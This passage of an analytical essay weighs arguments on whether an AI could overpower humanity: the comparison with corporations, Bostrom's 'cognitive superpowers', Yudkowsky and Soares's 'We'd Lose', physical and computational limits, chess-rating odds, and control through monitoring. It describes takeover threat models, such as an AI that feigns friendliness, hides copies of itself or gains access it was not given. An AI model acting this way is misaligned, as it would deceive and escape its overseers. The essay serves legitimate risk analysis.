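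The engineers could restart the plants because nobody was trying to stop them. ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, said nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, The Sun (Malaysia) reported. An adversary that controlled the same switches, whether a person or an AI, might have disconnected the plants again each time the engineers restarted them.

Carlsmith makes this distinction when he calls the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown "passive". A system that doesn't seek power may do a lot of harm, but the power it already has limits how much, and it won't resist when people intervene. He therefore finds it much harder to see how such harm could reach an existential scale before anyone contained it. The blackout supports his view, but it is evidence only about a failure that people repaired within a day. A longer blackout could have been far worse without any more intelligence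 behind it.

Faults in software can cross borders more easily. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that made Windows computers crash. The corrected version is timestamped only 78 minutes after the faulty one, according to CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), but about 8.5 million computers crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruption at hospitals and airlines. Five days later, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was above 97% of its earlier level, according to the company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

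The faulty file spread because CrowdStrike distributed it, so the company could stop the spread. A computer virus is harder to stop because it copies itself. An AI agent that copied itself could be harder still to stop if it could also work out how people were trying to remove it.

### The comparison with companies

Companies resemble an AI much more than trucks or power grids do, because they pursue goals and adapt when others oppose them. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thinks there is very little risk that intelligent robots will take over the world. But he argues that we already share the world with corporations, which are artificial agents, and that we need to find ways to make them behave responsibly.

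Grace uses companies to argue that the usual case for AI risk proves too much. She rewrites it with "corporation" in place of "AI system", roughly as follows:

1. Any given company is likely to be goal-directed, because this is economically valuable.
2. Its goals are likely to be very bad for humans if it pursues them far enough. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goals, and one that maximises revenue may be useful for some time before it does blatant harm.
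3. Companies can do things far beyond the ability of any individual. If most of them have bad goals, they will therefore either destroy humanity quickly or gradually gain control of the future.

Grace says a couple of parts of the original argument don't apply to companies, but they don't seem essential to it. The version about companies describes some real problems, since companies seek power and their goals differ from ours. Yet most people don't expect companies to end civilisation. Governments, courts and other organisations keep them more or less under control, and many people are glad companies exist.

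She expects people to reply that companies are made of humans, or are not smart or coherent enough to take over. If so, she says, the argument about AI must include these differences. Showing that AIs will be goal-directed, superhuman and imperfectly aligned is not enough, because companies are already all three. This seems right as a criticism of the short version of the argument, but it leaves open whether the missing premises are true.

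Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments*, say that companies have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, whereas AI systems may be able to keep improving until they are. A company employs only a small fraction of the world's people. It could still be dangerous if its employees were extremely well coordinated, but they only partly share its aims and have to spend much of their effort on coordinating.

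Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* describes companies as superhuman at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a much better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than choose its strongest player. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world. The article argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies often have worse strategies than their cleverest employees.

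A company cannot think faster than its people. AISafety.info observes that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. An AI might be able to act before people could respond, which would remove one of the checks on companies. But this argument applies only to AIs that are faster than people or better at strategy. A large group of AIs that worked at human speed and argued over decisions would share some of a company's weaknesses.

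**The people inside a company can refuse to cooperate.** Arbital contrasts companies with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Tobacco companies have sometimes behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, Arbital says, but their employees would presumably object to being turned into paperclips themselves. Directors' interests also differ from the company's. If one company assassinated a rival's chief executive, the people who arranged it could go to prison while the shareholders received much of the benefit.

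The East India Company ruled large parts of India with its own army, so a company can subjugate millions of people if a state allows it to. But the Company depended on huge numbers of Indian soldiers, who could turn against it, and on the British state, which could abolish its rule. In 1857 a rebellion began among its troops, and the following year the British government took over its territories.

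Carlsmith counts nations and companies as human agents because human abilities constrain them and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human corporation. He notes that this does not make them harmless.

The ability to copy itself makes an AI even more different from a company. A company that wants another thousand engineers has to find them, pay them and persuade them to stay, and each may disagree with the management. An AI with enough computers could run another thousand copies of itself. Arbital assumes that these copies would be perfectly coordinated. That is less certain than the copying itself, because copies with different tasks or information might disagree about what to do.

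Grace's comparison is strongest when we consider the outside forces that limit companies. Arbital points out that each company has to deal with governments, public opinion, trading partners and other companies of similar size. If many people had AIs and no single system was far ahead, AIs could face similar opposition, and competition might restrain them for some of the same reasons that it restrains companies. Arbital replies that one AI might improve so quickly that it left its rivals behind.

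The record of human organisations is also worse if we include governments, which are the most powerful ones. Some governments have killed millions of people and built nuclear arsenals. Companies have not built nuclear arsenals, partly because governments would not let them. So companies may be under control more because stronger organisations exist than because goal-directed organisations are safe.

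The difference between AIs and companies could also shrink as companies automate. If AIs replaced a company's managers, engineers and guards, the company would no longer need the consent of its human staff. It would still need people to buy from it, supply it and give it legal permission to operate, and they could refuse as long as they had another way to get what it provided.

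## What "godlike powers" means, and whether the argument needs them

Other organisations can usually restrain a company because it isn't far ahead of all of them. People who warn about superintelligence assume it would have a much bigger lead, and critics complain that this makes the machine effectively a god. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what "godlike" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

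An omnipotent being could do anything, whatever the laws of nature, and an omniscient being would know everything, including the future. No machine could be either, because even a very clever one could not send a signal faster than light or learn a particle's exact position and momentum at the same time. If the argument about AI risk needed omnipotence or omniscience, critics could reject it without knowing anything about computers.

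Technology can look like magic, depending on who is watching. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke's "third law" says that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, and *any sufficiently advanced intelligence* (2023) extends this to minds, which at some level would be "indistinguishable from God". A radio would have astonished a Roman, but it obeys the same physics as a catapult. A future machine might astonish us in the same way, but it doesn't follow that someone clever enough could build every miracle we can imagine.

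The weakest meaning of "godlike powers" is an advantage just large enough to win. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, taught itself chess in less than a day and then decisively beat the best chess program of the time. *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* predicts that AlphaZero could win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won a single one, and its author would bet a life's savings on it. "From this point of view, AlphaZero is godlike," the paper says, under a heading which says that superintelligence is not omnipotence. AlphaZero still has to follow the rules of chess.

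Proponents have sometimes invited the charge by claiming more than they need. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that an ideal superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. A reader commenting at Understanding AI cites this as an overstatement of what intelligence can achieve by itself. Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be under consideration, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". But thinking of a theory is much easier than finding out whether it is true. For an apple falling near the Earth, Einstein's predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. To test the theory, astronomers had to study Mercury's orbit and photograph stars during an eclipse.

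### Bostrom's superintelligences and superpowers

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, none of which is unlimited. One form, speed superintelligence, can do what a typical human mind can do, "but much faster", as Pablo summarizes it in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence*. If it ran 10,000 times as fast as a person, it could do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

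A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. Its members might be no smarter than we are.

In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". People usually mean this when they say an AI would be qualitatively smarter than us. It could have thoughts that we could not have even with more time, just as a dog could not understand a mortgage even if it had a thousand years.

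A person with enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand, so one could argue that quality comes down to speed. But at one step a second, a calculation of 10¹⁵ steps would take more than 30 million years, and the person might not understand the result.

Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises them as follows.

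| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, and persuading people to release it or do as it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
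| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom's superpowers are ordinary human activities, despite the name. He counts an AI's skill at one of them as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. That is a demanding standard, because an AI that could break into computers better than any living hacker would still not have the hacking superpower if all the world's security engineers together could keep it out.

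An AI need not start with all six. One that was very good at AI research might use that ability to give itself social skills. In the takeover Bostrom describes, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself, and it eventually does most of this work on its own. It then makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly while it prepares, and acts openly only when opposition no longer matters, perhaps starting by killing everyone.

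Part of this story is true almost by definition. If an AI is better at overcoming opposition than all its opponents are at opposing it, it has a good chance of overcoming them. The story still needs an argument that some AI could get that far ahead of everyone else while they were still able to interfere.

Bostrom asks what abilities an agent would need to take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about risks and internally united, and had no opponents. He answers that human intelligence would be enough. This suggests that the abilities an agent needs depend heavily on the opposition it faces. In a conflict with humanity, it would face eight billion people, and its abilities would have to be judged against theirs.

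### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think we would lose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the organisation that Karnofsky criticised in 2012. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "We'd Lose". It is about ability, so it takes for granted that an AI has come into conflict with us. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the main steps, which can be put like this:

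1. Humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, so something more intelligent could take their place.
2. A superintelligence would by definition think better than we do. It could also think faster, work without breaks and copy itself almost instantly, whereas producing a human adult takes about 20 years.
3. It could affect the physical world from inside a computer. It could pay or blackmail people, break into the systems that control critical infrastructure, and eventually operate robots.
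4. When one side is much better than the other, we can know who will win without knowing how.
5. Therefore, if a superintelligence came into conflict with humanity, humanity would lose.

None of these premises requires the AI to be all-powerful or all-knowing. Premise 1 depends on how closely intelligence is tied to power, which the computer scientist Ernest Davis, among others, disputes. Premise 3 is true of some existing systems on a small scale. AI Frontiers mentions Truth Terminal, an AI with an account on the social network X, which asked for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency donated by its audience. But collecting donations from amused strangers is much easier than gaining control of an army, and people would presumably give less if they thought they were at war with the AI.

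Premise 4 is the most distinctive part of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program that is far stronger than any human. You can predict that you will lose to Stockfish without knowing which moves it will play. If you could predict all its moves, you could play as well as it does. They call the result an "easy call" and the details "hard calls". This answers the common demand that they describe exactly how an AI would kill everyone.

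The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. We are confident about Stockfish because chess programs have beaten strong players in a huge number of games, all with the same rules and nearly equal starting positions. We have no such record of conflicts between superintelligences and civilisations. Stockfish would also lose to a beginner if it started with only its king, so its skill settles the result only when it has enough pieces. Similarly, an AI would need enough money, machines and accounts, and nothing guarantees that it would have as much as we do.

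Another difference from chess is that we don't know all the technologies that physics allows, which makes things harder for us. Stockfish's moves may be surprising, but they are always legal, and its opponents know all the rules. A general in 1930, by contrast, could not have planned a defence against nuclear weapons. If an AI could invent something equally new, our list of its possible attacks would be incomplete, whereas a chess player can list every legal move. However, "it will think of something" can be said against any defence, so we can't use this argument alone to tell when we would lose and when we would win.

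*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* tries to avoid the problem by defining intelligence as the ability to decide what happens despite barriers and active opposition. On this definition, building something more intelligent than all humans means giving up control to it, and the paper says that no further steps are necessary. The conclusion follows from the definition, but we learn little from it, because a machine that surpassed us at science and programming might not be more intelligent in this sense.

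Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely only on superintelligence. AI Frontiers reports that their book tells a fictional story in which an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" is enough to overpower humanity, because it is fast and can copy itself. If they are right, the objection about godlike powers does not apply to their argument, since some people are already geniuses. But their argument then depends heavily on many copies of the AI coordinating. Lawfare's review of the book lists whether such an attempt would succeed as one of three open questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle, and perhaps cannot.

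### Limits that apply to every mind

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also answers the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, according to *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's companion website. Everyone in this debate accepts those laws, but they disagree about whether the laws allow a machine to exceed human abilities by enough to defeat us.

**Some things cannot be predicted far ahead.** In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson examine chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. Forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess from historical averages. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every day. Its size after *t* days is then

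error(*t*) = error(0) × 2ᵗ.

If a superintelligence measured the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately than we do, it could forecast the weather only about ten days further ahead, because errors that double daily grow 1,024-fold in ten days. Another thousandfold improvement would add ten more days. Eventually it would reach uncertainties on the scale of atoms, which no instrument can remove. Heninger and Johnson think parts of human behaviour may be unpredictable for similar reasons, and this might make people harder to manipulate.

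They also use the example of pinball, where a tiny difference in the ball's path grows with every bounce. One commenter replies that expert players keep the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it, without trying to predict its whole path. Similarly, people live with unpredictable weather by building roofs. A con artist can't predict what a victim will be thinking next week, but can adjust the story each time they talk.

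This is a good reply, but it changes what the AI needs. A pinball player who walks away from the machine loses the ball. Other commenters point out that anyone steering a chaotic system has to keep intervening, and that opponents who react quickly can cancel the effects with much less intelligence. At Understanding AI, a reader says that the systems that control plasma, a hot electrified gas that behaves chaotically, are fast but not very smart. So chaos makes brilliant long-range plans less useful, and quick reactions and continued access more useful. An AI might have both, but people could try to take away its access.

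**Some problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently.** Pebblebed's *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is* objects that people who warn about AI usually start by granting it "godlike computational powers". NP-complete problems are a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem very hard to find. One such problem is deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list and return home within a given distance. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. A machine that checked a billion of them a second would need nearly two years, and with 30 cities it would need more than 100 trillion years. Better methods are much faster than checking every trip, but nobody knows one that stays fast for every large case. Almost all experts believe there isn't one, though nobody has proved it.

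Pebblebed finds this reassuring because the results apply to every possible program, however intelligent. We might even use hard problems to confine an AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

But a problem can be hard in general and still be easy enough in the cases that matter. Mathematicians have found the provably shortest tour for one list of 85,900 points, and a delivery company can use a route that is 1% too long. An AI could read an encrypted message without breaking the encryption, by stealing the key or tricking someone into opening the message. Chess shows most clearly that a problem's difficulty doesn't protect the weaker player. No program has solved chess, which would mean knowing the best move in every position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that people can easily judge better than Stockfish can, including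 an obvious draw in which White has extra pieces, but Stockfish still beats those people at chess.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel combines these objections in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*. In the television series *Doctor Who*, the hero can always think of a way out because the writers have put one there. In the real world, Hoel argues, many problems have no vastly better solution for a greater mind to find. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram describes a related limit, computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to learn what some processes will do is to follow them step by step.

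If Hoel is right about a particular task, being smarter brings little advantage in it. But to show that we are safe in general, his argument would have to hold for every task that could decide a conflict, and we know it doesn't hold for some. Engineers improved explosives by a factor of about a million when they moved from chemical to nuclear reactions, and nobody would have discovered this by making small improvements to dynamite.

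**Experiments and factories take time.** Suppose that a human team would need ten years to develop a new weapon, eight for thinking and two for waiting while experiments run. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but it would still have to wait two years for the experiments, so it would complete the project only about five times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), an engineer at the University of Michigan, similarly argues that separation from physical experiments is one of the main things holding back the AI systems used in science today, and that larger models will not fix it.

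An AI could reduce the delay by planning each test more carefully, running several at once or replacing some with simulations. Designers of space probes already work this way because they can't launch probes often. A fast-thinking AI would also choose projects with short experiments, such as those using bacteria, which divide in much less time than it takes to build a factory. It is unclear how much these methods could shorten the delay, because a simulation is only as good as the knowledge put into it, and that knowledge came from experiments.

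The same delays apply to humans, so they wouldn't stop an AI from winning a race to invent something. But they would give people time to notice, and two years is long enough to find and close a secret laboratory if somebody is looking for it.

**Physical power requires energy and matter.** Even a perfectly designed rocket needs fuel. Speculation about machines can quickly run into this limit, as with De Garis's asteroid-sized computer, which would perform 10⁵² operations a second. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each operation erased one bit, the computer would need about 3 × 10³¹ watts, the output of some 75,000 suns. It could in principle avoid this by running extremely slowly or by never erasing anything, but no one knows how to build such a machine on that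 scale.

Physics does count against some of the machines that writers have called godlike, but it does much less to protect us from more modest ones. Humanity already produces enough energy and owns enough weapons to devastate itself, and an AI would only have to redirect some of them. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the same companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that it doesn't matter how close a superintelligence could come to the limits of physical possibility. This seems right for the question of who would win, because humans have not reached those limits either. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagines ten trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times normal speed, with trillions of robots to carry out their instructions. They could not forecast next month's weather either, but they could presumably still overpower us.

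### How much better an opponent has to be

"Better than us" could mean slightly better or enormously better, and chess ratings give a way to see what difference this makes. In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. If one player is rated *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A draw counts as half a win, so if we assume for simplicity that there are no draws, *p* is the chance of winning. With a gap of 100 points, the stronger player wins about 64% of games, which is an advantage but not a godlike one.

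If the two play 101 independent games and whoever wins more of them wins the match, the stronger player's chance of winning the match rises to about 99.8%. Luck mostly cancels out over so many games, while the small difference in skill is present in every one. Casinos make money from a slight edge in the same way. For this reason, *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* insists that the danger is something a little more consistent than we are, "not an 'AI God'".

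If the stronger player, with the same skill, must win ten games in a row and a single loss ends the attempt, its chance of success is 0.64¹⁰, or about 1%. It would need a lead of about 460 points to have an even chance.

The rules can also favour the attacker. If it plays ten games, can survive any number of losses, and needs to win only once, it will probably succeed even if it is the weaker player. The table gives an AI's chances under all three sets of rules.

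| AI's rating compared with ours | Wins one game | Wins most of 101 games | Wins ten in a row | Wins at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points lower | 9% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 61% |
| 100 points lower | 36% | 0.2% | less than 0.01% | 99% |
| 100 points higher | 64% | 99.8% | 1% | more than 99.9% |
| 400 points higher | 91% | almost 100% | 39% | almost 100% |
| 800 points higher | 99% | almost 100% | 91% | almost 100% |

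Stockfish leads the best human by roughly 800 rating points. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* puts its rating at 3700, compared with a human record of 2882, which implies odds of about 100 to 1 in a single game. An AI with a similar lead over humanity could reasonably risk a plan with ten steps that all had to work, which would be too risky for an AI with only a slight lead.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* gives a numerical example that undermines the word "slightly". In an imaginary team game with ratings up to about 14,000, every additional 1,500 points triples the odds that a player's team will win. A player 12,000 points above average therefore has odds of 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. That player is nearly unbeatable only because eight substantial advantages, each tripling the odds, have multiplied together.

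A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that real conflicts are more like a single game with a lot of luck. Someone much smarter than a meteorologist would still struggle to predict the weather on a particular day next year any better than the meteorologist could. The extra intelligence would help on average over a long time, but a struggle for world domination might be over before then. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that any advantage is enough. It doesn't show that humans would win, because luck can help either side and we may not recover from even one loss.

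Real attempts would also not be independent. After a failed attack, people might close the security hole that the AI had used, or they might search for the AI and shut it down. The AI would also learn from the failure. If it had hidden copies of itself in several countries, it might lose very little from one failure and could try again with a different method. But if people could find and delete every copy after the first failure, it would have only one attempt. With a lead of 100 points, that attempt would fail about a third of the time, so the AI would have good reason to wait until its lead was larger.

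## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

A chess player with a much higher rating will usually win, because ratings are calculated from the results of games. Intelligence has no such built-in connection with success in a struggle for power, although many people act as if it does. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) attributes the race to build superhuman AI to the idea that "intelligence = power", with each competitor betting that it would be the best holder of that power. Whether the idea is right depends first on what we mean by intelligence.

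### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In 2007 Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter condensed dozens of earlier definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave it a mathematical form. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

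This definition makes "smarter means more powerful" almost a tautology, since power-to is also an ability to achieve things. It isn't quite one, because our world, with eight billion people who may resist, would take a very long program to describe and so has a tiny weight in the sum. An agent could get a high score mainly by solving simple puzzles and still be hopeless at politics. The score also covers all possible starting positions, so it doesn't show what the agent could do from one in particular, such as a locked cell.

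In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence in much the same way. Someone then asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, a definition he writes would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

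The example is a little unfair to Legg and Hutter, because they ask how an agent would do in many environments and Stalin succeeded in only one. But it still supports Patel's broader point. In 1916 Stalin was living in exile in a Siberian village, and twenty years later he ruled the Soviet Union. He had not become much cleverer in between, but his position had changed.

People also use "intelligence" to mean skill at abstract problems, such as those in mathematics, programming or an IQ test. In this sense, "smarter means more powerful" is a claim about the world that could be false. An argument about AI risk can go wrong by switching between the two meanings, for example by treating machines' progress on problem-solving tests as evidence that they are getting better at achieving goals of every kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against a similar shortcut. It accepts benchmark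 scores as evidence about an AI's capabilities, but says that assessing the danger also requires connecting those capabilities to a particular deployment, a plausible way for things to go wrong, and the consequences.

### Power from authority and trust

Patel thinks that power in the real world comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Trump, for example, is powerful because the American government gives him a lot of authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. Patel considers games such as Go and Diplomacy misleading because people designed them to reward strategic reasoning. AI companies are currently making their systems smarter by training them on specific valuable tasks such as coding. He doubts that skill at these tasks has much to do with power, and points out that physicists don't run the world.

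Even if intelligence helped people gain power a great deal, we shouldn't expect the greatest physicists to be in charge, so their absence is weaker evidence against a link than it seems. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5, which social scientists would usually regard as strong. The most powerful of eight billion people would then be, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. That is very clever, but more than five million people would be cleverer.

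The true correlation between intelligence and power may be much lower. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians seem to be only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Grace doubts that humans are too similar for differences in intelligence to show their full effect, because the range of human performance is often wide. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, and computers took around four decades to get from amateur level to world champion. However, practice accounts for part of that range, so chess may exaggerate how much people differ in general intelligence.

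Intelligence may matter more for groups than for individuals. Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, says that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, but a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. National IQ figures are contested, and wealth may itself raise test scores through better schools and nutrition, so the correlation doesn't show how much intelligence contributes. Patel's historical example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in normal commercial ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink the world.

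A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay also appeared, replies that a genius at physics may be an idiot about people, while a politician may have no idea what physics makes possible. An AI trained on the right data could in principle understand both, and thousands of copies of it could work together. This argument shows that one system could have the skills of both a physicist and a president, but not how it would get a president's authority, which voters and officials would have to give it.

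Patel's view is reassuring if people can judge whom to trust and take back authority from anyone who abuses it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they could do this with a superintelligence. It argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have comparable mental abilities, and that core requirements of governance fail when they don't. Yet parliaments are already able to regulate nuclear engineers whose work few members understand, because other engineers check the work and explain it to them. The gap in ability would be a more serious problem if no independent expert, human or machine, could check what an AI had done.

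### The chimpanzee argument

Introductions to AI risk often support the link between intelligence and power by comparing humans with other apes:

1. Humans have far more power than chimpanzees.
2. They have it because they are more intelligent.
3. Therefore an AI that was much more intelligent than humans would have far more power than humans.

In his book *Better without AI*, the writer David Chapman disputes the second premise. For hundreds of thousands of years, he says, humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a big difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution and not because people had become innately more intelligent. The Industrial Revolution is an even clearer case, since average income per person has risen more than tenfold since 1820, far too short a time for human brains to have evolved much.

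Chapman puts the start of human dominance too late. By 30,000 years ago, people had crossed the sea to Australia and were hunting mammoths in the Arctic, whereas wild chimpanzees have never lived outside tropical Africa. But the mammoth hunters also depended on culture, since no one could have invented sewn clothing, hunting weapons and ways of storing food all in one lifetime.

Culture can't be the whole explanation either, because a species has to be intelligent enough to acquire it. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as if she were a child. After years of training, she could say about four words. A chimpanzee's vocal tract is badly suited to speech, and other chimpanzees later learned more than a hundred hand signs. But no chimpanzee has learned to use human knowledge as a child does, even when raised among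 people.

Grace also attributes human power to culture, writing that human-level intelligence without inherited culture gets you "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Grace illustrates this with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America, can get drinks from across the oceans. Much of Bob's power comes from intelligence, but nearly all of that intelligence is other people's.

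Unlike Alice, an AI could start by reading much of what humans have written. Carlsmith answers the doubt about human intelligence by pointing out that AIs could also form groups and share information. They might even do this better than we do, since a copy of an AI starts with everything the original has learned. Grace guesses that AIs would easily surpass humans at getting information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. If so, AI is not much less of a threat, even though Chapman is right about why humans became powerful.

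His argument does change what an AI would need. People learn some things by living in a society, copying habits and working alongside others, and an AI might not find those things on the internet. Someone who buys a factory benefits from the intellectual work of the people who designed it, even if nobody wrote that work down. Bob can use the world's technology only because he has money and rights, and an AI might have neither. Its owners would presumably receive the income from its work, and Grace expects an AI without rights to be at a disadvantage in trade and politics.

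### How far ahead one superhuman AI would be

Grace uses "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She thinks people often imagine that such a system would quickly have better technology than the rest of the world, and that this confuses what one person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI slightly smarter than von Neumann shouldn't be expected to design better weapons than a hundred thousand people can.

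She allows for an exception where success depends on the best individual. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Society as a whole can't solve it either, so the first AI to do so would surpass all of humanity at that task while being only a little better than the best mathematician. How much this exception matters in a conflict depends on how many of the tasks involved are like this. Finding a single flaw in a computer program may be such a task, but building and supplying an army is not.

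Humans would also have AI tools. Grace observes that an AI agent in 2022 could have made pictures much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist in 2022 with an image generator. She thinks agents would keep an advantage at quick tasks, because stopping to use a tool takes time, but that the delay hardly matters for a large decision. Someone buying a house, for example, has time to use a calculator. The delay would matter more in a conflict that depends on fast reactions, and Grace lists rapidly changing strategic situations among the cases that would favour agents.

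An AI agent's values would be hard to verify, so employers might choose a slightly less capable combination of people and tools that they trusted more. This would slow the transfer of power to AI, but only while employers would accept the lower performance.

Grace also questions whether greater intelligence must eventually outweigh other advantages, such as money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty. Elephants, for example, are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. She distinguishes two claims. The first is that whoever has more control today will tend to have an even larger share tomorrow. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain a larger share even if someone else starts with more control. The argument for AI takeover needs the second claim, because humans start with nearly all the control, and Grace knows of no good reason to believe this second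 claim.

Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't control them, so greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control over another species. Elephants have never tried to control gnats, though. Humans have tried to eradicate mosquitoes, with mixed results. But humans started with less control than many of the animals they later displaced, including large predators, so a more intelligent species can overcome an initial disadvantage. Chapman would add that this took a great many people and a very long time.

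According to Grace, the outcome may depend on how much thinking AIs do in total. A takeover would probably fail if all the AIs combined could do little more than one von Neumann, and would probably succeed if they could match a million human civilisations. We should also count only the thinking that AIs direct towards taking power. Suppose AIs do as much thinking as a tenth of humanity, a tenth of it serves goals of their own, and a tenth of that is about gaining power. The result is

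0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of humanity's thinking. Grace expects such a small share to be too little to grab much power quickly. But a thousandth of eight billion people is eight million, eighty times as many as worked on the Manhattan Project. If they cooperated on a single plan, 0.1% could be plenty.

How soon AIs could reach any of these levels is also uncertain. People who expect a sudden takeover often rely on a feedback loop in which AIs build better AIs. Grace replies that feedback loops run at very different speeds. For example, technology already helps us improve technology, and that process has taken centuries. If AIs improved slowly, people would gain experience resisting smaller attempts to take power.

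Her last objection on this subject concerns the difficulty of taking over. World domination would help most people achieve their goals, but they never attempt it because it would be extremely difficult and require vast resources. An AI might find it easier than a person would, but it would have to be much easier before conquest became the best way to achieve a goal such as increasing a retailer's market share. An AI that could overpower us easily would therefore have more reason to do so.

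Grace concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI, but that catastrophe is not overwhelmingly likely. Most of her objections carry weight in scenarios with one or a few AIs just above human level, but much less in scenarios with a very large number of AIs.

### Keeping capable systems from becoming powerful

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. The argument that superintelligence will escape control, as they describe it, is that growing capability gives AI systems more power, and humans then lose control of the powerful systems. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will inevitably become powerful, and they look for ways to align the systems' goals with human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect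 capability to keep growing, but they would put more effort into preventing capable systems from becoming powerful, for example by monitoring them and limiting what they can access.

They think companies would have good reasons to cooperate, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. This is plausible for mistakes that customers notice, but that incentive would not help much against an AI that worked reliably until it had enough power to do something else. People also don't fully control how much access an AI has. The model that hacked Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI used its capability to get access nobody had given it.

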